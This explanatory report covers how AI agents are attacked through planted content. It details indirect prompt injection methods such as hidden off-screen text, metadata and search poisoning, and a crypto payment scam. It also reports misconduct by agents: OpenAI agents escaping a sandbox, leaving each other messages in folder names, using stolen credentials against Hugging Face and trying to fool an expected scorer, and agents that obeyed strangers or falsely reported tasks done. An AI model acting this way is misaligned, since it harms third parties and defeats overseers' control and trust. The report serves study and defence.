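# How AI agents hold up in hostile environments, and the traps that third parties can set for them

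## What AI agents are and who might set traps for them

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. On each pass, the agent reads its surroundings, chooses an action, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a command line, and reads the result. People use agents to shop, sort email, write code and test computer networks for weak points. Criminals can use them to break into the same networks. An agent acts on what it reads, and strangers write much of that material. A trap is content or a service that somebody places where an agent will encounter it, to mislead, stop, delay, identify or exploit the agent.

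### A short errand

Suppose a user asks an agent to reorder printer ink from the cheapest shop that delivers by Friday. The language model at the centre of the agent takes in text (and, in newer models, images) and produces text. It cannot open a web page itself, so the software around it, which engineers call the harness, does that. The harness also supplies the tools, passes results back to the model, and sets time limits and permissions.

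The harness first gives the model standing instructions from the company that built the product, the user's request, and a description of the available tools. The model outputs a request to search for ink prices, and the harness runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model then receives all the text again, including the results, and requests one of the shop pages, which the harness fetches and adds as well. After a few rounds, the text includes two prices and a delivery date. The model requests a purchase, and the harness either places the order or pauses for the user's permission. All the text the model has when it chooses its next action is called the context. If a shop page gives a false delivery date, the ink comes late even though every part of the loop has worked as designed.

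An agent's harness can greatly change how it behaves. In an August 2026 technical report on a break-in by its own agents, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked computer systems outside its assigned task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran in a production harness with the accompanying standing instructions, instead of a bare research set-up. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and they do not separate the effect of the harness from that of the instructions because both were changed together.

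### Orders and reading matter share one channel

An email program can display a message containing an instruction to delete the whole mailbox without deleting anything, because it doesn't process the body of a message as commands. A language model has no such separation. It receives the user's request and the contents of a shop's web page as a single sequence of text. The harness can label the source of each part, and developers train models to give the user's words priority. But the labels are also text, and the training makes the model more likely to prioritize the user's words but falls well short of guaranteeing it.

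A developer also can't have the agent ignore every instruction in the material it reads. The ink shop's page may include an instruction to choose a printer model before the price appears, and an agent that ignored it would never finish the errand. The agent has to decide which instructions to follow based on their content and their place in the context.

Outsiders can try to steer an agent by planting instructions in material it reads, a technique security researchers call indirect prompt injection. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, a test of six leading models, notes that anyone who can edit a web page can hide instructions there, and that a public review, comment or calendar invitation is enough. The attacker needs no access to the model, the harness or the user's computer, because the agent already has the user's passwords, files or payment card.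 An older term for the pattern is a "confused deputy", a program that another party tricks into misusing its authority.

An agent's adversarial robustness is how well its behaviour holds up when someone shapes its surroundings to make it fail. This differs from ordinary reliability. A shopping agent that mishandles one page layout in a thousand is reliable enough for most purposes, but a fraudster who discovers that layout can build every page that way. Robustness also depends on what the attacker can do. An agent may withstand a stranger who can leave only one comment on a site, but fail against someone who runs the site or who can adjust the attack after each failed attempt. *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues on the preprint server SSRN, compares the problem to that of a self-driving car that has to recognise a tampered road sign. The comparison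 understates the difficulty in one respect, because a passenger can see the sign, while a website can detect that its visitor is an agent and serve it a page that no human visitor sees.

### Who sets traps, and for which agents

The agents at risk differ mainly in whom they work for. A user's agent does legitimate work for a person or a firm. An attacking agent breaks into computer systems, either for criminals or for testers the owner has authorised. A third kind has broken out of the limits its developer set and is doing something nobody asked for.

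| Who sets the trap | For which agents | What the setter wants | A typical trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Users' agents | Passwords, private files, payments | Orders hidden in an email or a web page |
| Site owners and sellers | Users' agents that shop or summarise | Praise and sales | Loaded wording, or a hidden request for a good review |
| States | Users' agents, in bulk | The spread of false information | False statements in sources that many agents consult |
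| Network defenders | Attacking agents, and agents that have slipped their limits | An alarm, a delay or a halt | Fake passwords, decoy machines, text that sets off a safety mechanism |
| Pranksters | Whichever agent comes by | Amusement | A silly order in a comment or a profile |

Franklin and colleagues name commercial, criminal and state motives. They do not list pranksters, who belong in the table because they need only a comment box to set a trap. Some people who set traps are harder to classify. Franklin and colleagues cite a study by Keuper of scientists who hid white-on-white text in their manuscripts, telling any language model that reviewed the paper to recommend it. The study describes the practice as self-defence against automated reviewing, but a journal editor might well call it fraud.

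A criminal's hidden instruction and a defender's fake password exploit the same weakness, which is that an agent acts on its context and has little means of checking who wrote it. A user's agent reads pages that strangers control, whereas an attacking agent inside a company's network reads files, settings and credentials that the company controls. The company can therefore plant a honeytoken, a fake credential or record that raises an alarm when somebody reads or uses it. It can also plant a refusal trigger, text on a forbidden subject that sets off a model's or provider's safety mechanism and halts the agent.

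Companies that build models face an awkward trade-off. If the same model powers a shopper's assistant and an attacker's tool, training it to disregard planted instructions protects the shopper but also deprives the attacker's victims of this defense. They can still use honeytokens, which are bait and contain no instructions to disregard. An agent that ignores every injected instruction will still take a honeytoken if it looks like a working key.

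### DeepMind's six classes of trap

Franklin and colleagues classify traps by the part of an agent's functioning they disrupt. Content injection targets perception by hiding instructions in parts of a page that software parses but people don't see. In a test by Verma and Yadav on 280 web pages, such instructions changed the summaries that models wrote in 15 to 29 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Semantic manipulation needs no instructions, because the wording or mood of the material skews the agent's reasoning. In one example, Ben-Zion and colleagues had shopping agents read distressing stories before choosing groceries on a budget, and the agents' baskets became less nutritious.

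Cognitive state traps corrupt what an agent remembers or looks up. Many agents search a store of documents before they answer, and Zou and colleagues found that a few carefully written false documents in a large store could reliably change the answers to questions an attacker had chosen. Behavioural control traps target an agent's actions directly. In one case study, a single crafted email caused Microsoft's M365 Copilot, an office assistant, to bypass its own filters and send everything in its privileged context to a destination the attacker controlled.

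The remaining classes of trap affect more than a single agent. A systemic trap exploits the tendency of agents built on similar models to respond alike. For example, a forged financial report might make thousands of trading agents sell at once. Franklin and colleagues offer this as a scenario and give as a precedent the 2010 stock-market "flash crash", in which trading algorithms amplified one large sell order. A human-in-the-loop trap uses the agent to target the person supervising it. They also cite an incident report in which invisible text on a page made AI summarising tools repeat ransomware commands to users as if they were steps for fixing a fault.

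The paper is a taxonomy and reports no new experiments. Its percentages come from other people's studies, which used different agents and measured success differently, so they can't be used to rank the classes. The evidence is also uneven. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* quotes Franklin as writing on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, while the paper itself describes systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as more theoretical. The paper is the better guide, since its support for market cascades comes largely from economics and older trading software, and it calls one systemic variety, in which several agents assemble a payload from harmless-looking fragments, "currently more hypothetical".

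The Decoder also reports that traps that induce an agent to start up a hostile assistant work 58 to 90 per cent of the time. In the paper, those rates are for a related attack by Triedman and colleagues, in which hostile content made a coordinating agent route work through agents that its user had never meant to involve. Franklin and colleagues present that attack as early evidence that the assistant trap is feasible.

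The sorting is still useful, mainly because it shows how little any single defence covers. A filter that finds hidden text on a page will miss a visible, well-written article that misleads. However, the paper takes the viewpoint of someone protecting users' agents. Its definition of a trap covers any content engineered to misdirect an agent, which includes a defender's decoy, but it does not list defenders among its trap setters.

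### The Hugging Face break-in

Defenders' interest in traps grew sharply after July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It had disabled some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for a smaller share.

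The agents could install software through an internal package store called Artifactory. From July 8 they left one another messages in its folder names, and they used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. On July 10 one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the site, and posted them for the other agents. The next day an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers expose secrets. According to OpenAI, the agents then went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI made the connection on July 20.

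METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files, and estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so the totals are more reliable than the interpretation.

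The episode shows how much the text that agents come across can influence them, even when nobody has set a trap. OpenAI lists messages from other agents among the causes of the incident, alongside impossible tasks and long running times. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

According to METR, the agents worked out within hours how to generate the secret codes that counted as proof of success. They held back because they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject codes obtained improperly. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put that check in place. The agents spent days on ways to fool the check they expected, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on a search for ready-made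 solutions. On METR's reading, expecting to be watched led the agents to spend a great deal of effort, as a defender who plants decoys would hope, but it also led them into another company's network.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attackers' log contained more than 17,000 recorded events, a volume that made the defenders' work difficult. When staff gave the material to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' safety mechanisms blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an intruder. The team had to run an openly available model on its own machines instead. A refusal trigger is meant to exploit the same kind of safety mechanism in an attacking agent, one that reacts to text regardless of who sent it. It will not help against an attacker whose model has no such mechanism.

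At the Black Hat security conference in August, OpenAI's advice to defenders included using decoys. According to the passage transcribed in Cox (2026), *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach*, honeytokens make an agent unsure whether a credential it has found will work or give it away, and "uncertainty ultimately slows down an attacker". Rob T. Lee, writing for the security-training institute SANS, argues that defenders should deploy deception "liberally", because agents cannot easily tell real credentials and systems from fake ones, and a touched decoy gives a clear alarm amid thousands of faint signals. He draws this recommendation from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which he co-wrote.

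None of this advice comes from a case in which a decoy caught the OpenAI agents. Cox writes for Tracebit, which sells decoys, and he worked out afterward, stage by stage, where its products might have raised an alarm. A honeytoken could plausibly have helped when an agent tested 14 stolen credentials, because one fake among them could have alerted its owner as soon as the agent tried it. Cox concedes that Tracebit cannot say whether text meant to halt the agents outright would have worked, because the company did not know which models or harness were involved.

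## How agents fare in tests and in real deployments

Researchers measure an agent's robustness mainly by attacking it, a practice called red-teaming. The best agents have improved greatly on this measure since early 2025. A few groups have also deployed agents among real people who were free to misbehave, and those agents sold stock at a loss, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. The tests and deployments used different models and counted different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

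### How testers score an attack

An attack on an agent has an objective, a surface and a payload, to use the terms *GreyZone* (2026) applies to automated red-teaming services. The objective is the violation the attacker wants, such as an unauthorised payment. The surface is whatever the attacker can write to, such as an inbox or a product review, and the payload is what the attacker puts there. An attempt can be one payload or a long exchange in which the attacker adjusts each message to the agent's last reply. Success rates per attempt from two tests may therefore reflect very different amounts of effort by the attacker.

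The easiest test to run replays a fixed set of saved attacks against each new model. Every model faces the same attacks, but the set becomes outdated as developers learn to block them and real attackers invent others. An adaptive attacker, human or automated, watches how the agent responds and tries something else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences whose reported attack success rate was zero. Zou argues in a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, that fixed tests give a false sense of security. The main alternative is the public competition, which Zou helps organise.

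Competition organisers pay many people to act as adaptive attackers. NIST, the US standards agency, calls such contests a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack. Afterwards, the organisers usually compile the successful attacks into the next fixed test set.

Most reports give a per-attempt rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Many also give the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, which matters more when an attacker can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases. The attacker's chance of success rose to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with 100.

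### The 2025 competition

From March 8 to April 6, 2025, Gray Swan ran a contest in attacking AI agents, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to violate policies. The contest used 44 scenarios with simulated tools. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including some against every model.

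Some contestants attacked directly, by typing to the agent as its user. Others planted instructions in material the agent would read, such as a log file. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time and indirect ones 27.1 per cent. The gap was widest when the goal was to make the agent take a forbidden action, where direct attacks succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time and indirect ones 36.8 per cent. Only the indirect figures are relevant to traps set by third parties, because a direct attacker is the agent's own user.

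Those percentages are successes divided by user sessions, and a session presumably held several attempts. The rate per attempt is much lower, since 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only about 3.4 per cent. Zou's figure of one violation in every 25 chats, or 4 per cent, is closer to that rate. "27 per cent" and "one in 25" may therefore describe the same contest.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks for a fixed benchmark, Agent Red Teaming (ART), and ran it on 19 models. Depending on the model, attacks succeeded on 20 to 60 per cent of the target behaviours with one query. With ten queries, they succeeded on nearly all of the behaviours for most models. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer.

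The ART benchmark was useful for about a year. In *Prompt Injection Robustness*, hugobowne reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a single ART attack succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, and even 100 attempts left the attacker's chance of success near zero. According to TechFeed, Anthropic has since dropped the benchmark because its models were close to the best possible score. The models had learned to withstand the attacks of spring 2025, but testing them against new attacks required a new collection.

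### The 2026 competition

Dziemian and colleagues report on the successor contest, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. All the attacks were indirect. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent email, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing message in the inbox. The attacker has to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

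Under the rules, an attack also succeeded only if the agent hid the harmful action from the user. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model then scored the agent's final reply for any sign of it. This makes the success rates lower than a plain count of harmful actions, and it reflects the danger in real use, where few users read an agent's full log.

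The attacks succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks worked most often on agents that called tools such as email or shopping services, at 4.8 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for agents that operated a screen and 2.5 per cent for coding agents. Capability was again a poor predictor of resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score around 85 per cent on a set of hard science questions, but attacks succeeded 4.8 per cent of the time against Kimi K2 and 8.5 per cent against Gemini.

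Even the 0.5 per cent figure needs careful interpretation. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. For most models, successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate, so the attackers were not running out of ideas when the contest closed.

Dziemian and colleagues also replayed successful attacks on other models. They selected 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, and these worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on every other model. An attacker who succeeds against Opus 4.5, the hardest target, can therefore often reuse the attack elsewhere. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical texts, which framed the agent's situation as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

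Unlike real attackers, the contestants could read the conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. The paper calls its results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. The models had reasoning switched off in most cases and are now old. Gray Swan relaunched its arena for agents in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

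### What the system cards report

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, reporting how it did in safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 came out on July 24, and Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes its main comparison. Anthropic developed the test with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes, and it replayed 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on September 3 with results on 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests of early 2026. Late in the year, Gray Swan opened its own public tracker, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the first results.

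| Model | Attack set | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 attacks | 2.0% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,130 attacks | 5.5% | Schneier |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 1,130 attacks | 16.5% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,130 attacks | 20.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 attacks | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks | 8.5% | OpenAI |
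| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | Gray Swan's tracker | 94.3% | iAfrica |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different scores, so readers can't reliably compare scores across attack sets. These rows don't show, for example, that Opus 5 is four times as robust as Astra. The ranking within each attack set means more, and there the newer model from each company does much better than the older one. In the tracker, Anthropic's models, which by then included Claude Opus 5.5, came close behind Google's. Nvidia's result matters because anyone can download that model and build an agent on it.

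Almost every row comes from one company's attacks. Gray Swan draws on its arena contests for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. But after the 2026 competition, the organisers gave each participating developer the attacks that had worked on its own models, to help it fix the weaknesses. Part of a later improvement may therefore reflect practice on closely related attacks.

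OpenAI's internal figures raise a similar doubt. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company built an automated adaptive attacker to test its models, partly because recent models had saturated the common tests. Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's failure rate of 0.21 per cent, the chance of at least one success in fifteen independent attempts would be only about 3 per cent, but Gray Swan measured 8.5 per cent. Gray Swan's figure is the safer one to use, also because OpenAI trained Astra by the GPT-Red method and so had already exposed it to a similar attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such percentages don't give the probability of a breach in production.

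Results also vary with the setting. In February 2026 Anthropic reported on Claude Opus 4.6 in several settings. The lowest success rate for attackers, according to VentureBeat, was in a restricted coding environment, where all 200 attempts failed. The highest was when the model operated a graphical screen. There, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. The type of attacker matters too. Only 0.5 per cent of single attacks from the fixed set succeeded against Opus 4.8, but VentureBeat reports that an automated adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03 per cent of single attempts in a coding environment. Safeguards cut that to 2.09 per cent.

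The most striking claim is in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. That is an excellent result, though 129 is a modest number. If the scenarios were a random sample of what browsers meet, the true rate of successful attacks could still be up to about 2.3 per cent, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of trials.

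Two security vendors have published much worse results. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Segal (2026) ran eight leading models through 147 hostile office scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but that claim no longer holds, since Gray Swan's tracker puts the model's failure rate at 2.5 per cent within 15 attacks. Both vendors sell protection against the attacks they measure. Still, long office tasks may expose weaknesses that short scenarios miss, and the disagreement shows how much results depend on the choice of scenarios.

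One test in OpenAI's card is closer to ordinary work. It placed agents in realistic email, messaging and sales applications, with ambiguous instructions, look-alike files and complicated permissions. Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 3.4 per cent of cases, compared with 18.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding a policy on when to ask for the user's approval reduced these rates to 3.0 and 8.0 per cent. The policy did not reduce Astra's data leaks, which were at 4.3 per cent without it and 4.5 per cent with it.

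### Agents with open inboxes

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave agents email accounts, the chat service Discord, file storage, a command line and persistent memory. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. The paper presents eleven cases.

Agents obeyed people who were not their owners. They disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands on their own systems, and used computing resources uncontrollably. Some accepted false identities, and unsafe habits spread from one agent to another. In the worst cases, an outsider gained partial control of a system. Several agents reported finishing a task when the state of the machine showed they had not.

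The study is exploratory and gives no success rate. Its cases were chosen as representative examples, and the twenty AI researchers who took part are not typical of the people who would write to an agent. It does show that these failures occur in a working set-up. It also shows that an attacker doesn't need to hide a payload in a document when a stranger can write to the agent, ask for something and get it, which the competitions barely cover. The false reports are worrying because an owner who relies on the agent's own account of its work may not learn that anything went wrong. The 2026 contest required concealment for the same reason.

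### A shop in the lunchroom

In 2025 Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the first month, when the agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Its instructions were to make a profit from popular products and avoid bankruptcy (reproduced in part in Willison, *Project Vend*). The agent could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers over the office chat system.

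Claudius lost nearly 20 per cent of the store's value in about a month, according to Ground News' *Here's What Happened when AI Was Put in Charge*. Some of the loss came from its own mistakes, such as inventing a supplier and pricing goods below cost. Its customers, who were Anthropic staff, also talked it into bargains and goaded it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

The second phase brought newer models, better tools and a managing agent called Seymour Cash. The December instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The most useful changes were mundane: Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and it was instructed to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The manager cut discounts by about 80 per cent, but it tripled the number of refunds, doubled store credits and approved roughly eight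 requests for leniency for every one it refused. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

The staff then tried other tricks. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, and both agents were ready to sign for 400 pounds until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Another reported shoplifting, and Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the managing agent, someone claimed without evidence that a whole department had backed one choice. Claudius believed it, and soon announced that a member of staff called Mihir was the company's actual chief executive. The project's human overseers had to reverse the appointment.

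None of these episodes cost much, partly because a person still had to approve each purchase from suppliers. Anthropic suspects that many of the errors came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend trying to be nice. The company had added no special defences against manipulation. When its staff lost interest, Anthropic handed the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who found new ways to get free goods.

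Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the job, Vending-Bench. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (ypyl, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 earned $8,017 on the second edition, against a previous best of $5,478. It also mentions price collusion, deception and false claims, which suggest a ruthless shopkeeper, whereas the agent in the real shop gave in easily. The comparison is loose, because the real shop ran on older models, and Opus 4.6 might have driven a harder bargain with the staff. But Anthropic itself remarks that simulations "only get you so far", and a rising balance in one doesn't show that an agent could handle a customer who lies about a vote.

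### Why test figures mislead in both directions

Test figures exaggerate the danger because every attempt in them is an attack, while most pages that an agent reads are harmless. The next section covers how common planted instructions are online. Contest attackers are also better than most. They compete for prizes and can see the conversation, and a few very skilled people account for a large share of the successes. Fixed test sets skew the figures further because they keep only attacks that have already worked on some model. Developers also often run their tests with production safeguards switched off, so a user's agent may be better protected than the model tested.

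Other features of the tests make agents look safer than they are. In the 2026 contest, the attacker had one text and the agent had one turn, so the attacker couldn't build trust over a week or return with a better story. Real agents run longer and hold real permissions. They also deal with other agents, and Microsoft has studied such interactions in simulated marketplaces. Incident statistics leave out undetected attacks, so a low count in production is hard to interpret.

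The most serious difficulty is that testers can only score harmful actions they have written down in advance. Claudius, the vending machine agent, was fooled by the election of a false chief executive, which nobody preparing a test for it would have thought to include. A low attack success rate is good evidence about the objectives on the tester's list and weaker evidence about any others.

### From one attempt to many encounters

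Small failure rates add up. Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of giving way each time it meets an attack. It survives one encounter with probability 1 − *p*, and if the encounters are independent it survives *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p*, the chance of failure in each encounter, is 0.5 per cent, the rate for Opus 4.5 in the 2026 contest, then the probability that the agent gets through 200 encounters without a failure is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one failure is about 63 per cent.

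| Failure rate per encounter | 10 encounters | 200 encounters | 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 33% | 86% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 63% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Here *n* is the number of hostile encounters, which are much rarer than pages. An agent that met one attack in every 10,000 pages would have to read two million pages to encounter 200 attacks.

Real encounters are not independent, as the test results already show. At 4.7 per cent per attempt, the formula predicts that an attacker on Opus 4.5 would succeed at least once in 38 per cent of cases after ten attempts and in 99 per cent after 100. Gray Swan measured 33.6 and 63 per cent. The likely reason is that 4.7 per cent is an average over easy and hard scenarios. An agent that fails 47 per cent of the time in a tenth of its scenarios and never in the rest has the same average, but after 100 attempts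 the attacker would have succeeded in only that tenth. When scenarios vary in difficulty, the true figure is always lower than the one the formula gives for the average.

Copies of one model also tend to fail together. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had beaten Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. When thousands of users' agents read the same planted text on a popular page, the outcome is therefore closer to one shared result than to thousands of independent ones. The expected number of failures is still one for every 200 encounters when *p* is 0.5 per cent, but the failures come in clumps with long quiet stretches between them. Most single users will see no failure on most days, but a company that runs ten thousand copies of an agent could see many of them fail at once.

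The failure rate also changes over time. In the 2026 contest, successes against several models came faster after a few thousand attempts, possibly because contestants had found methods that worked and reused them. Developers lower the rate by patching the weaknesses they discover. An agent with a lasting memory may carry the effects of one failure into its next encounter, as when the agents in *Agents of Chaos* passed unsafe practices to one another. The formula gives the chance of a first failure from a clean start. Once an attacker has altered an agent's notes or files, its *p* may be much higher than the measured value.

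## Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Contest organisers put the attacker's text directly in front of the agent. On the open web, an attack works only if the agent finds the text, mistakes it for legitimate instructions, and has a tool that can carry them out. Most planted instructions fail at one of these steps, so very few victims are known, even though thousands of these instructions are online.

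### From planted text to payment

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security firm Zscaler in July 2026, describes a scam that uses every step of the route. A site poses as documentation for a Python library (a package of ready-made code) to trap agents that help programmers.

The fraudster ran the site, so planting the text was easy. To get an agent to open the page, the fraudster filled it with phrases that programmers search for when an installation fails, which pushed it up the search results.

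The fraudster also hid a block of instructions from human visitors by positioning it far off the left edge of the screen. An agent could still read it, because an agent's harness often extracts text from a page's underlying code. The same claims appeared in the page's structured metadata, a machine-readable description intended for search engines. Zscaler suggests that some agents trust such metadata more than ordinary prose.

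The model then had to treat the text as guidance. The instructions presented a $3 developer key as the fix for an error supposedly caused by a missing licence. To an agent trying to get code to run, buying the key looks like part of the job. An agent with a payment tool could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the fraudster's address. After a cryptocurrency payment, the site produced a fake key, so the agent could report success to its user. Human visitors saw the same payment options on the visible page.

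### Where attempts usually fail

The best evidence on the middle steps comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), for which Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a colleague searched web pages and server responses for planted instructions. They confirmed about 15,400. About 70 per cent were in places that a browser doesn't display, such as code comments, metadata and the headers that a server sends with a page. An agent that works from screenshots won't see these, and a harness that extracts only a page's visible text will drop most of them.

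A model may also ignore planted text that reaches it. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing planted text, with each page supplied in one of four formats. Compliance was highest, at 8 per cent, among smaller models that received plain text. It fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent in formats that preserved the page's structure. This is probably because plain text removes the clues to where a sentence came from, so an instruction from a hidden block looks like any other sentence. Although extraction discards much of the planted text, it therefore makes what survives more convincing.

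An agent without safeguards can still fail every time. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney reports a laboratory test of one such agent, an email summariser. Text hidden by common web-page tricks took over every run that included it. Commercial products, by contrast, add filters, such as the detection models Google uses to protect Gemini.

A model that obeys a hidden instruction may still be unable to carry it out. An agent that can only summarise can't send money, though it can still mislead its user. An agent with a wallet may have to ask before it pays, and a Zscaler researcher told SC Media that a human should approve every transaction.

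The attacker's gain is the hardest part of an attack to observe from outside. The cryptocurrency address on the fake documentation site had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested. Zscaler thinks the attacker may have used the address in earlier attacks, and it reports no payment from a real user's agent.

### What people have planted on the web

Khodayari and colleagues took most of their data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched the pages at 1.2 billion addresses from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about it. More than half the matches from the archive were false alarms. The others contained 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. The rest of their data came from two services that scan internet-connected machines.

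At that density, an agent that opened pages at random and obeyed the instructions on 8 per cent of the planted pages it opened would do so about once in 1.5 million pages. Agents don't open pages at random, and search poisoning exploits this. A phrase search also misses instructions with unusual wording. The estimate is still a useful corrective to contest figures.

Site operators had planted about 81 per cent of the instructions in the archive. Another 18 per cent were in material that outsiders supply to a site, such as job postings, and only 2 per cent were in user comments. Across all three sources, about 4,000 instructions were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to expose visiting bots, and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. The most common text, with 3,504 copies, was a request for the model to return random numbers.

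Google searched the same archive, which adds a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion pages each month. It looked for familiar prompt-injection phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent of each match, and had people review the results. Most initial matches were again educational material. Google also found many pranks and a small number of attempts to steal data. It reported that the malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but it published no counts, so the number of malicious pages is unknown. The archive omits most social media, where Google says prompt injections have also appeared.

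Two security firms published individual cases instead of a census. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live sites that Forcepoint found while hunting for threats. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, lists 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing the instructions. The examples below are grouped by what the agent is told to do.

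| Aim | What the text asks for | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Prank | A change of tone, or a nonsense word in every summary | Google, Sewani |
| Site owner's wish | Extra context in a summary, or no crawling | Google |
| Promotion | Praise for one business, or a referral to a particular site | Google, Sewani |
| Denial of service | A visit to a page that never finishes loading, or a refusal to answer | Google, Sewani |
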